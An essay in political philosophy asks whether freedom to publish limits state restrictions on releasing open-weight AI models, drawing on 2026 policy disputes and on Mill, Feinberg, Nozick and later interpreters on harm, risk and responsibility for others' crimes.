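# Should freedom to publish AI research limit restrictions on releasing open-weight models?

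## What is released, and what a restriction would stop

Some AI developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Suppose a laboratory is about to post the weights of a highly capable model, and officials want to stop it because they believe the model could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. The laboratory answers that it is publishing research, and that a free state does not decide in advance what researchers may publish. Political philosophy has to address whether the state may stop the release anyway, and how much the freedom to publish should count against doing so, before law or engineering can.

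This case nearly arose in July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model that one independent index ranked third in the world, and promised to post the weights on July 27, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren 2026). That same month, China's Commerce Ministry was discussing curbs with other developers, up to a ban on public release, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026).

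The question became a policy dispute in the United States that summer, when the Trump administration considered sanctions and trade bans against Chinese open-weight models, then held back after the technology industry objected, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Most of the measures described in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) would have applied to American companies that use such models, not to a laboratory's publication of them.

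### What a person gets with the weights

A language model is a large mathematical function. It turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and predicts the next piece of text. The model's design fixes the order of these operations, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly, over a huge number of steps, until the predictions are good. The result is a file of weights. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released openly in 2024, the file holds about 405 billion numbers and takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per number, or 405 gigabytes if each number is rounded to fit in one byte.

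A file of that size does not run on a laptop. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Beyond Release* that the rounded version needs at least eight specialised processors, which cost about $200,000 at early-2025 prices, not including servers. Small models can run on a personal computer, including a cut-down relative of DeepSeek's R1 with 8 billion weights. So people can run a released model only if they own the hardware it needs or can rent it from a cloud company.

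Most people use AI through a hosted service. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and the user sends requests through a website or a programming interface. The developer can log a request, refuse it, change the model at any time or close the account. Someone who has a copy of the weights doesn't depend on the developer's service. They can work offline, keep confidential data on their own computers and use the same version for years. They can also study the model's internal activity, fine-tune it (train it further on data they choose) and give the result to others. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning, but Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, found it more expensive and more restrictive than fine-tuning an open-weight model.

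After an intrusion into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face, the company that runs the main public repository of open models, wanted to use AI to read the attacker's log. The log was full of working attack code, and hosted models refused to process it because their providers could not tell a defender from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on their own machines. According to Uren, they got through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days, and no sensitive data left the company. An attacker running the same model would also have had no provider to block the work.

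Weights differ from the other things AI researchers share. A paper explains a method, but a reader who wants the model must still pay to train it. Source code is the program that trains or runs the model. People can read it and argue about it, but without the weights it yields only an untrained model. Training data is what the model learned from, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that some research needs it. With the weights alone, researchers cannot trace how a bias in the data became a bias in the model, or check whether test questions had leaked into training. Weights reveal little about how anyone made the model, but the recipient can use them at once. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer "open-weight" to "open source" for most such releases because the recipient can use and change the model but could not rebuild it from scratch.

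Commentators disagree about whether freedom to publish covers model weights. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights serve mainly as instructions for machines. According to a second essay on the same legal site, Lawfare, language models have a clear claim to count as pure speech.

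### Why the moment of release matters

Three features of open release carry most of the dispute.

Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. A developer can ask distributors to take the model down, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies and can pass them on directly. A hosted model can be withdrawn. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its hosted models. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for every customer in the world (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). No order could withdraw published weights in this way. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues 2026), a joint work of Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, notes that a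 developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. That is a reason to wait when in doubt, though waiting also forgoes whatever good the release would have done in the meantime.

The developer also cannot monitor what people do with the model. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three places where it might run. On a user's own computer, nobody else monitors its use. On a general cloud service, the developer still sees nothing by default. A platform dedicated to hosting models at least knows which ones it is running, and a developer could arrange some monitoring with it. Monitoring is therefore hardest on users' own computers, where they also have the most privacy.

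Finally, people who hold the weights can remove the safeguards that the developer built in.

Both sides of the debate in summer 2026 agreed on much of this. By August 3, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed Microsoft's open letter against prohibiting open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories grant that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, raised the same difficulties in July while arguing for compulsory safety tests, and added that the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models.

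The three features mainly affect when officials can act. With a hosted model, they can allow the launch, watch for harm, and step in when it appears. A restriction on releasing weights is most effective before any outsider has used the model, when the evidence of harm is a forecast, so anyone who defends stopping a release has to defend acting on forecasts.

Some control remains after release, though. Drawing on long experience with open-source software, Dries Buytaert (2026) argues in *Responsibility follows control* that control moves to the repository that distributes the file, the company that builds it into a product and decides which tools it may use, and the user. A Tech Policy Press contributor on the other side of the debate wants the state to outlaw open models that fail safety assessments, and argues that a US ban can reach the repositories and cloud companies people would need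 to get or run a dangerous model.

### The restrictions, from mildest to strongest

"Restricting open-weight models" can mean anything from requiring a form to imposing a criminal ban. The table lists seven such measures in rough order of severity.

| Measure | What the developer must do | Effect on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Report what it is releasing, which tests it ran and what risks it found | Burdens it |
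| Liability after harm | Pay if the release leads to harm for which the law holds it responsible | Burdens it |
| Compulsory testing | Test the model, or let outsiders test it, before release | Burdens it, if no result can block release |
| Delay | Wait for a set period | Stops it for a time |
| Release to vetted users | Give the weights only to people who have passed a check | Stops publication, permits sharing |
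| Licensing | Obtain permission first | Stops it unless officials agree |
| Ban | Keep the weights private | Stops it |

The main dividing line in the table is between testing and delay. Restrictions above it let the developer decide whether to release the weights but make release more burdensome, while those below it give the decision to someone else or make the developer wait. Lawyers call a rule a prior restraint if it prevents publication rather than penalizing it afterwards. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) classifies restrictions on open release as prior restraints.

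Some proposals cross the break, and testing proposals are the most likely to. In June 2026 Amodei proposed that outside testers examine the largest models and that the government have the power to block those that do badly. Under the proposal, as quoted in Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Tougher AI Regulations Beyond Transparency*, a release "should be blocked or reversed" if the model fails. The release of open weights can be blocked but not reversed. A test that officials can use to refuse release is in effect a licence, so a defender of free publication who accepts testing should ask who acts on the result.

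Registration is similarly ambiguous, because it adds only a small burden to publication if the office must accept every filing but amounts to licensing if the office can refuse one. China proposed export controls on AI technologies on October 16, 2026, and from that day exporters had to register certain transfers abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft does not restrict access through websites and apps, exempts technology that is already public, and applies scrutiny only to transfers of the model itself. Six days after the proposal, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that two developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed registration for open release, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

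Enough liability can have the effect of a ban, even though it formally prohibits nothing. Axios reports that the White House once considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Under such an order, the publisher could still publish, but many hosts would probably take the files down. Vetting users, by contrast, may restrict less than it seems to. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's release of the first LLaMA model in March 2023 to show that limits on who may use a model are hard to enforce, so weights meant for some people may effectively become available to everyone.

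The order in the table is therefore only a guide. A licence granted within a week may burden a laboratory less than a fixed six-month delay, and a small university group may fear an open-ended lawsuit more than either.

### Three questions and two answers

People who argue about open weights often conflate three questions: whether a developer should release a particular model, whether professional norms should discourage such releases (for instance through conference and repository rules or the disapproval of colleagues), and whether the state may forbid them. The answers can differ. A laboratory may have a right to make a reckless release, just as a newspaper may have a right to print a story it would do better to leave out. In that case, colleagues may criticize the release and a repository may decline to host the model, but the state must not interfere. A developer can also keep its weights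 private for any reason, including profit, without having to justify the decision, but a state that uses force to keep them private owes everyone a justification.

Much writing on the subject addresses whether a developer should release a model. Tse and colleagues offer developers a procedure for judging risks before release. Norms are weak so far. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard in 2025, so one company could freely publish a model of a kind that another thought too dangerous to open. Weak norms do not by themselves make state coercion legitimate, though they may tempt people to turn to it. The most important question here is whether the state may restrict release, and it has two main answers.

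On one view, the freedom to publish limits what the state may do, whatever the consequences. Officials may warn the public, argue with the laboratory, pay for defences and punish anyone who attacks, but they may not stop the laboratory from publishing. Philosophers call this a side-constraint, a limit that rules out certain means of pursuing any goal and is not itself a goal to be traded against others.

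The rival answer treats freedom to publish as a strong reason against interfering, but one that other reasons can outweigh. Officials must weigh it against the risk of catastrophic misuse, meaning the deliberate use of a model to cause mass death or comparable damage. Buytaert takes this approach. He would allow publication by default and block it only on clear evidence both that release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools already do, and that blocking would reduce the danger rather than just move it to another country or channel.

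Suppose everyone, including the laboratory, accepts that a release adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills a million people, an expected loss of a thousand lives. Someone who treats the freedom to publish as a weighty factor will want to know how solid the estimate is, what good the release would do, and whether a milder measure would be enough. For someone who treats that freedom as a side-constraint, the figure may give the laboratory a powerful reason to hold back, but it doesn't permit the state to restrict the release.

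The public argument in 2026 was almost entirely about weighing benefits against harms, even among opponents of restriction. The signatories of the open letter appealed to innovation, competition, customers' control and better security. Amodei replied that attackers may gain more than defenders, especially in biology. Neither the letter nor his reply relied on a right to publish.

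## What the Harm Principle allows and forbids

The Harm Principle, which the English philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* in 1859, is the best-known liberal test of when society may use force against its members. Mill held that society may exercise power over adults against their will only to prevent harm to others. Other people may argue or plead with them for their own good, but may not force or punish them for that reason. Mill extended the same freedom to people who act together, provided that their purpose involves no harm to others, so a laboratory can invoke it as well as a lone researcher.

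Mill meant the Harm Principle to restrain public opinion as well as law, because he thought social pressure could be harder to escape than a statute. In Chapter IV of *On Liberty*, he allows people to avoid someone whose conduct they disapprove of, and to warn others, even if that person harms nobody else. He considers these ordinary consequences of being disliked. People may inflict suffering as a punishment only if the person harms others. Some conduct hurts others without violating their rights, and Mill would let public opinion, but not the law, punish it.

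Mill bases the Harm Principle on utility rather than "abstract right". He understands utility broadly, to include people's lasting interest in developing and improving. Anyone who cites him to defend a freedom that holds whatever the consequences has to explain how an argument from consequences could support it.

### The separate defence of opinion

Mill protects the freedom to publish opinions, even though he grants that publishing affects other people and so might seem to be among the acts that society may control. He thinks this freedom matters almost as much as freedom of thought and rests largely on the same reasons. In chapter II, he denies that any government, however popular, may silence an opinion, even one that a single person holds against all mankind. He argues that the loss falls mainly on everyone else. If the opinion is true, they lose the chance to correct an error. If it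 is false, they lose the clearer grasp of the truth that comes from answering it. Often the opinion is partly true and supplies something that the accepted view lacks. Even when the accepted view is wholly true, people who never hear it contested come to hold it as a prejudice and in time lose sight of its meaning.

Mill argues that people may rely on a belief only because others have had every chance to refute it and have failed. Governments levy taxes and fight wars on judgments that may be mistaken, but he denies that this entitles them to suppress opinions they sincerely believe to be dangerous, because censorship removes the chance to refute those judgments. Calling an opinion harmful instead of false doesn't justify censoring it, since its harmfulness is also a matter of opinion and needs the same open debate.

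The protection has a limit, which Mill illustrates in chapter III of *On Liberty*. A newspaper may print the claim that corn-dealers starve the poor, but someone who says this to an excited mob outside a corn-dealer's house, or hands it round the mob on a placard, may deserve punishment. In that setting, the words are "a positive instigation to some mischievous act". In a footnote to chapter II, on the killing of tyrants, Mill adds that the state may punish someone for urging a particular killing only if an overt act has followed and is probably connected to the urging.

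Posting weights to a public repository looks more like printing an opinion in a newspaper than handing a placard to a mob, because the developer addresses nobody in particular and doesn't urge a crime. But the most likely reason for treating the newspaper more leniently is that its readers have time to cool down and hear the corn-dealers' side. That reason applies poorly to model weights, since someone who downloads a model to plan an attack has already decided to attack, and counter-arguments don't reduce the help the model gives.

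### When someone else does the harm

Suppose a stranger uses a laboratory's released weights to break into a hospital's computers. The stranger does the harm with a tool the laboratory supplied. Mill's wording does not settle whether the Harm Principle lets the state restrict the laboratory, and his interpreters have disagreed about cases like this since the 1970s.

On the harm-causing reading, which D. G. Brown proposed in 1972, the state may restrict only conduct that itself causes harm to others, or at least endangers them. On the harm-preventing reading, any restriction that prevents harm to others is eligible, whoever would have done the harm. David Lyons defended this reading in *Liberty and Harm to Others* (1979), relying mainly on how Mill applies the principle. Mill thinks, for example, that the state may compel people to give evidence in court and to save a life. The harm-causing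 reading has trouble explaining why the state may compel a rescue, since someone who walks past a drowning swimmer did not put the swimmer in the water. Its defenders can answer that Mill says people can cause evil by inaction, though philosophers dispute whether an omission can be a cause.

Mark Tunick defended the harm-causing reading again in *J.S. Mill's Puzzling Position on Prostitution and his Harm Principle* (2024). Britain's Contagious Diseases Acts of the 1860s restricted prostitutes in order to limit sexually transmitted disease. Mill opposed the Acts before a Royal Commission, pointing out that clients, not prostitutes, carried the infection to innocent people. Tunick concludes that Mill would coerce only those who are "the morally relevant cause" of a harm. Applied to AI, this protects the laboratory, because the damage results from an attacker's free decision to misuse the released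 model.

*J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, a reply to Tunick, considerably weakens Tunick's case. Mill told the commission that if the state examined the women it should examine the men too, which would be odd if he thought the state could not restrict the women. His preference for targeting the men has other explanations. He thought examination was more degrading for women, and he feared that the state would seem to condone prostitution. Elsewhere he wanted the law to pursue receivers of stolen goods, because without them nobody could steal for a living. In that case, as when someone urges a killing, another person commits the final wrong. These examples fit Samuel LaSelva's middle position from 1988, that the state may restrict anyone who forms part of the sequence of events that ends in harm. So Mill's text gives little support to the claim that the state may restrict only the final wrongdoer,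 but it is compatible with both LaSelva's position and Lyons's.

If the only danger from releasing open weights comes from other people's deliberate crimes, Tunick's reading gives the state no ground for stopping the release, whereas LaSelva's and Lyons's would both let officials consider stopping it. LaSelva's and Lyons's readings differ when a restriction would achieve nothing. Suppose an equally capable model is already on every repository, but an attacker happens to use the new one. The laboratory is then part of the sequence that led to the harm, so LaSelva's reading would still let officials consider a ban. On Lyons's reading the ban is not eligible, because the attacker would have used the older model instead. Lyons's harm-preventing reading therefore requires officials to show that their restriction would work, even though it seems to allow more restrictions.

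If only prevention counts, the state could in principle also compel people who had no part in the release. It could order a company with good defensive software to protect hospitals from the attack, much as it may order a bystander to attempt a rescue. Mill accepts this kind of compulsion, but only as an exception for clear and grave cases.

### The sale of poisons

In chapter V of *On Liberty*, Mill discusses the sale of poisons. If people bought poison only to commit murder, he writes, the state would be right to ban its manufacture and sale. But people also want it for useful purposes, so a restriction aimed at murderers burdens innocent buyers too. He adds that such a restriction infringes the buyer's liberty, not the seller's. Applied to AI, this argument shifts attention from the laboratory to the people who would download the model, such as the Hugging Face staff who used one to investigate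 an intrusion in July 2026.

Mill agrees that the state may take precautions against crimes before they happen. He trusts this power less than the power to punish, because officials can truthfully say that almost any legitimate freedom makes some crime easier. He therefore looks for precautions that hinder criminals but barely affect honest buyers.

Mill's harm principle allows the state to require labels on poisons because, he argues, no buyer can wish not to know that a bottle contains poison. The equivalent for open weights is a published account of the model's abilities and the tests it failed, which helps honest users avoid accidents. But it may also help criminals, because an attacker could learn from it which model is unusually helpful with pathogens and download that one. The state could reduce this risk by asking the laboratory to give officials the details and the public a summary.

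The other is a register in which the seller would record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the quality and quantity sold, and what the buyer said the poison was for. If the buyer had no prescription, the law might also require a witness. Mill expected these rules to make it much harder to misuse poison undetected, without making it much harder to buy. A repository could similarly verify the identity of everyone who downloads a dangerous model and log their stated purposes, perhaps with a university or employer vouching for them.

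A log of model downloads would help investigators less than a register of poison sales. A shopkeeper meets the customer, while a repository deals with an account that may carry a false name and belong to someone on another continent. A more serious difference is that weights can be copied. A bottle of poison holds a fixed number of doses, so the police can learn something from the quantity recorded, and a buyer who gives half of it away has less left. Someone who downloads weights can pass them to a thousand people and still have a perfect copy, and none of those people will appear in the log. Investigators who find poison in a body can also trace it back to the shops that sold it, but an attack planned with a model may carry no trace of the copy used.

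Mill rejects requiring every buyer of poison to bring a medical certificate, because that would make buying it for honest purposes always expensive and sometimes impossible. Requiring a licence for every user of every open model would face the same objection. But Mill objects to requiring a certificate "in all cases", which leaves a little room for requiring one in a few, such as for the most dangerous models. It leaves only a little because he could think of no method other than a register of sales that would deter criminals without significantly restricting everyone else.

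Mill's compromise therefore largely fails for weights, and he does not say what a state should do without it. The passage doesn't directly settle whether the state must leave the trade free, since anything stronger than a register burdens the innocent, or whether Mill could be lenient because a poisoner usually kills only a few people. Mill's method is to look for the place where a record would deter crime without obstructing honest use. For the largest models, that place may be the cloud companies that rent out the hardware, since they already have to bill their customers. But small models would escape the record, and honest users would lose some of the privacy that drew them to open weights.

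Mill's views on public houses suggest how a state might regulate model repositories. He would let only people of good reputation run public houses, and would let the state withdraw a licence if people used the house to plan crimes. He objects to limiting the number of houses just to make drink harder to get. By analogy, a state could set rules of conduct for sites that host dangerous models, but it could not close sites merely to make AI models in general harder to find.

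### Does the principle make publication a side-constraint?

Someone who believes that the state may never stop a release might try to derive this from the Harm Principle as follows:

1. The state may restrict conduct only to prevent harm to others.
2. Publishing does not itself harm anyone. Any harm comes from what other people later choose to do.
3. To release weights is to publish.
4. So the state may not stop a release, however much harm other people would do with the weights.

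Even if releasing weights is publishing, the conclusion follows only on a narrow reading of the Harm Principle like Tunick's, which allows restrictions only on conduct that causes harm. On Lyons's reading, premises 1 and 2 are compatible with a ban, because stopping the release may prevent other people from doing harm.

On the narrow reading, the argument would protect any act that helps a criminal, not only publishing. The state could not make a shopkeeper who sells poison keep a register, because the shopkeeper murders nobody, yet Mill says that it could. A defender may reply that Mill calls trade "a social act", which society may regulate. But then the state may still place burdens on someone whose customer does the killing, so the laboratory needs a better defence than the fact that someone else carries out the attack.

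The Harm Principle states a necessary condition for restriction, but not a sufficient one. Mill writes that damage to others, or the probability of damage, "can alone justify" interference, but he warns that it does not always do so. For example, whoever wins a place through a competitive examination gains from other people's disappointment, and society rightly leaves the losers to bear it. The principle therefore rules out restrictions that prevent no harm, but it does not determine whether restrictions that do prevent harm are right or wrong.

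The principle is best understood as ruling out certain reasons before officials weigh anything. They may not withhold a model from adults because users might come to depend on it, which would be paternalism, or because they are disgusted by what the model writes. In Mill's view, offence at another person's opinion does not count equally with that person's feeling for it, just as a thief's wish to take a purse does not count equally with the owner's wish to keep it.

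A ban on Chinese models to shield American companies from cheaper rivals would also fail, but interpreters disagree about why. Tunick takes harm to mean the violation of a right, and since nobody has a right to be spared competition, lost sales do not count. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* treats lost sales as harms, but argues that society declines to prevent them because open competition serves the general interest. On that reading, officials may consider the harm to domestic firms, but the benefits of competition outweigh it. This reading seems better, because Mill uses competition as an example of harm that does not justify interference. On either reading, the ban would also infringe the liberty of people who want the models.

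Under this screen, improving people's characters can never justify restricting them, however large the improvement. In this limited sense Mill gives publishers a side-constraint, though it limits the purposes for which the state may act, not the means it may use. Officials can evade it by citing security when their aim is to protect an industry. Asking whether they would restrict a domestic model with the same abilities can help detect this.

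Mill does not always apply the Harm Principle consistently. He lets the state forbid indecency in public, and Tunick (2022), in *John Stuart Mill's Passage on Pimps and the Limits on Free Speech*, points out that Mill also seriously considers restricting what pimps may say for reasons other than preventing harm. Mill left that case undecided, partly because it seemed odd to punish an accessory while the principal goes free. That problem does not arise with open weights, because the attacker who uses them also commits a crime.

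Once the reason for a restriction is harm to others, Mill says that whether interference would serve the general welfare becomes "open to discussion". He notes that people may behave better if society leaves them to their own judgment, and that control may cause greater evils than it prevents. He also distinguishes "a definite risk of damage" from merely contingent injuries. But he gives no formula for comparing a tiny chance of an enormous harm with a large chance of a small one, a gap that Joel Feinberg tried to fill in the 1980s. On Mill's terms, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills a million people entitles officials to consider a restriction, but they must still show that it would serve the general welfare.

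### The reply from chapter II

Mill's defence of opinion is a better starting point than the Harm Principle for those who want a stronger constraint on restrictions. Jacobson (2000), in *Mill on Liberty, Speech, and the Free Society*, argues that Mill treats free speech as one of the basic rights that make a society free, and that it limits what the state may do even to prevent harm. On this reading, society may interfere with some particular acts of expression, but not simply because they are harmful. Jacobson rejects the usual interpretation of *On Liberty*, in which Mill begins with the Harm Principle and derives from it a protected sphere of harmless acts. That interpretation would force Mill either to pretend that speech never harms anyone or to let officials weigh its harms case by case, and Jacobson holds that he does neither.

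The text strongly supports this interpretation. As Jacobson stresses, Mill refuses to compare the usefulness of tolerating a given opinion with the usefulness of censoring it, and he defends its expression even when people feel sure that its consequences are pernicious. The list of basic liberties in chapter I of *On Liberty* also supports this interpretation, because Mill attaches a condition about harm to the freedom to live as one likes and the freedom to associate, but not to freedom of opinion.

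If this protection covered weights, it would rule out most of the stronger restrictions. A developer who releases weights publicly isn't urging anyone to commit a particular crime, so the state would have little ground to punish the developer as an instigator, even after an attack, and no ground to impose a delay, a licence or a ban beforehand. The protection would be close to a side-constraint, although Mill would defend it by its long-run value to humanity, whereas the American philosopher Robert Nozick based his side-constraints on the inviolability of individuals.

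Mill's reasons probably do not extend that far. They concern opinions, which can be true or false and which people understand better after arguing about them. A state can stop a release and still leave the laboratory free to publish papers, deny that the model is dangerous and campaign against the decision. In that case, as Mill says of taxes and wars, a government may act on a judgment that might be wrong, provided that everyone remains free to show that it is.

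That proviso matters here because outsiders may need the model itself to show that a forecast of danger is mistaken. Officials who ban a release and also keep independent researchers away from the weights make their own forecast very hard to refute, and so come close to assuming their own infallibility, which Mill condemned. Giving critics supervised access would meet much of his objection, but it would not satisfy a laboratory that regards publishing the weights as free speech in itself.

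## Risk, and harm done by someone else

Posting a model's weights does not itself injure anyone. Harm follows only if someone else downloads the model, decides to attack someone and succeeds. A state that blocks the release is therefore restricting the publisher to prevent a harm that might never happen and that would be another person's crime. Mill did not settle whether a state may restrict people because of a mere risk of harm, or because of harm that others would do.

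### How likely the harm must be

In *Harm to Others* (1984), the philosopher Joel Feinberg holds that the need to prevent harm to others is always a good reason for a criminal law, though other reasons may outweigh it. He added rules for applying this principle because, as he later explained in *Harm to Self* (1986), it is too vague to tell legislators what to do about harms that are only moderately probable. Two of these rules bear directly on open weights. The graver a possible harm is, the less probable it has to be to justify prohibiting the conduct that threatens it. It is also reasonable to accept more risk from conduct that is more valuable to the person doing it and to everyone else.

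Under the rule about gravity, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic may justify a restriction that the same chance of a burglary would not. Under the rule about value, a model that thousands of hospitals would use should be tolerated more than an equally dangerous model that few people need. To apply either rule, officials must compare the size of a harm, its likelihood and the value of what they would forbid. A liberal harm principle therefore already involves weighing, even for someone who rejects paternalism as firmly as Mill did. Feinberg admits that with his rules the principle loses "all semblance of factual simplicity and normative neutrality".

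A liberal might avoid the weighing by letting the state forbid only conduct that actually does harm, but this would legalise attempted murder whenever the attempt failed. Husak calls that result absurd in *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses* (1995). He also shows that adding "or risks harm" to the principle would let the state punish pupils for leaving school early, since they are arguably more likely to victimise others than pupils who stay. Forbidding only unreasonable risks, as Feinberg sometimes words the principle, would still require weighing. Building bridges, practising medicine and driving all endanger people, and nobody can say which of these risks are unreasonable without weighing them. Husak gives the example of the speed limit on the New Jersey Turnpike. If 55 miles per hour is reasonable and 60 is not, safer cars could make 60 reasonable.

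The problem is worse when the possible harm is catastrophic, because Feinberg's rule about gravity sets no minimum probability. A virology textbook in a public library has some tiny chance of helping someone start a pandemic. If officials may offset any improbability by imagining a higher death toll, the principle protects nothing, including that textbook.

A rigid rule would not help much. Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that theories giving some reasons infinitely more weight than others risk becoming irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical when those reasons apply only with some probability. If preventing mass death had that kind of priority, officials would have to ban anything with the slightest chance of contributing to it. If they counted only chances above one in a thousand, ten developers could each release a model just under that threshold,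 even though the ten releases together created a chance of nearly one in a hundred.

A better defence starts from Feinberg's presumption in favour of liberty, which, as James Edwards describes it in *Harm Principles* (2014), the state has to rebut. Officials who want to stop a release would then have to explain who could use the model to do things they cannot do already, and what those things are. Describing how a disaster might conceivably happen would not be enough. The withheld model might also have helped a researcher find a vaccine in time, and officials who count one remote, unsupported possibility have to count the other.

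This presumption protects the library textbook, but it protects a new kind of model less securely than its defenders may hope, because nobody has a record of what people do with such a model. If officials need strong evidence of harm before they can restrict it, that evidence might come only from an attack. Feinberg's rules let officials act on less evidence as the possible harm grows, though how much less is a matter of judgment.

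One of Husak's conclusions helps the laboratory. Suppose Jones runs a school for bank robbers. The state may close it, but Husak doubts that any bank teller has a right that Jones not teach the class, because rights are supposed to override the kind of balancing that decides which risks are reasonable. The teller does have a right not to be robbed. By the same reasoning, the people a release endangers have a right not to be attacked, but no right that the laboratory withhold the weights. So if the laboratory has a real right to publish, the state can set only a balance of interests against it. But such a balance is enough to close Jones's school, because Jones has no special right to run it, so the laboratory has to show that releasing weights is more than an ordinary liberty.

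### When someone else decides to do wrong

Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, notes that a person who enables a wrong usually creates less risk than the person who commits it. The enabler's risk is the chance that the other person will act, multiplied by the chance that the action will do harm. Releasing a model to a large public can remove this difference. Suppose that a million people download a model, that each has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack, and that one attempt in a hundred succeeds. The chance of at least one successful attack is then about 1 per cent, the same risk that a single attacker creates by trying.

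Many people think it matters whether a harm depends on a further choice, even when the probabilities are equal. In chapter 6 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines a country about to use a device that has a one-in-forty chance of inflicting the damage of war on its neighbour. Nozick thinks the neighbour may strike first in self-defence. He thinks it may not strike a country that is only building up its army, even if the build-up is just as likely to lead to war, because that war would require a further decision.

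Lawyers have a similar rule for cases in which someone else makes the further decision. The rule, which Bazargan-Forward quotes from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law*, is that if a second person freely and knowingly brings about a harm, and was not acting in concert with the first, the first person normally bears no criminal responsibility for it. On this view, a laboratory would normally bear no criminal responsibility for harm a terrorist did with its model. In *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation*, Abrams (2023) explains this relief by arguing that a court should trace responsibility backwards from the injury and stop when it reaches causes sufficient to absorb that responsibility.

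Critics have found it hard to say why a later choice should have this effect. The criminal lawyer Sanford Kadish thought the source of the idea "a bit mysterious", and Bazargan-Forward calls it "an intuition in search of a foundation", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. Nozick himself rejects one possible foundation, that each wrong carries a fixed amount of responsibility and the final wrongdoer uses it up. He writes that "responsibility is not a bucket", since two people who commit a murder together can each receive the full punishment.

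The relieving view is most attractive when the first person only influences the second. *The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms* discusses the theory that beggars who sit quietly in a run-down street signal to criminals that nobody polices it, and objects to punishing people merely for affecting other people's criminal choices in this way. It seems unfair that a beggar should lose the use of a street because of what a burglar infers from seeing them there. But released weights can supply a means of attack as well as influence what people believe, and T. M. Scanlon's well-known defence of free expression was about harm through belief.

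### What Nozick's principle covers

Nozick suggests that an act is not wrong, and that nobody may prohibit it, if it would be harmless without "a further major decision to commit wrong". He makes an exception for an act that someone plans as a prelude to the wrong. He observes that this would protect people who merely make other people's crimes easier, for example by "publishing the plans of the alarm systems of banks". Releasing weights would seem at first to qualify easily for the same protection, since weights have far more innocent uses than a plan of a bank's alarm.

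Nozick words the principle much more cautiously than the example suggests. He introduces it with "perhaps", and he leaves open whether the state may prohibit acts that clearly serve only to help others do wrong. He is writing about people who join or strengthen a private protection agency in a society without a state. If they later attack their neighbours, the wrong decision will be their own. He therefore also offers a weaker principle, which forbids interfering with people merely because they may later choose to do wrong. He says that this is enough for his purposes, declines to choose between the versions, and gives no theory to explain the distinction.

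The difference matters for open weights because a country that arms only for defence can make sure it never uses its weapons to start a war, while a laboratory cannot control what strangers do with a model they download. Nozick therefore did not show that the supplier of a dangerous thing is immune from restriction, although he plainly found the idea attractive.

Nozick is more helpful to the laboratory on timing. Officials want to act before a release because they cannot recall the weights afterwards. Nozick considers a similar complaint from people who watch a rival agency grow and know that they will be too weak to resist it later. He replies that it is "not absurd" to make them wait if the rival has good reasons for its actions and has not committed itself to any wrong. A laboratory can say the same of itself. But "not absurd" is a modest claim, and the people in Nozick's example know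 whom to watch, while officials may not know who would misuse the weights.

### Blame, compensation and restraint

The opposing view is that the state may restrict foreseeable help to wrongdoers even when the helper has done nothing blameworthy. In *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, Duff and Marshall (2015) consider someone who leaves a gun and ammunition in a car, where a thief might find them. Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch would ask whether the owner had some "normative involvement" in the thief's later crime, for instance by leaving the gun there to help him. Duff and Marshall also find it plausible that citizens have a duty to consider how their conduct may help others do harm. But people will disagree about what such a vague duty requires, so a prudent legislature will write definite rules about who may own a gun and how they must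 store it.

Definite rules also apply to people whose conduct is safe. Some unlicensed gun owners are as careful as any licensed owner, and some drivers know they can drive safely with slightly more alcohol in their blood than the law allows. Duff and Marshall argue that a principle aimed at harmful conduct cannot justify punishing these people, because their conduct endangers nobody. A principle aimed at preventing harm can give a reason for the rule, since the rule may reduce deaths overall. The same would be true of a licence requirement for releasing weights, which would bind even a laboratory that had tested its model thoroughly and was right to think it safe.

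Much of the dispute comes from confusing three things the state might do to a supplier: blame and punish it, make it pay for the damage, or stop it in advance.

Blame depends on what the supplier knew and how it acted. A laboratory that ignored alarming results is to blame even if no attack ever happens, but if it tested carefully, found no serious danger and released the model in good faith, it is not to blame when an attacker later discovers an ability that nobody had noticed.

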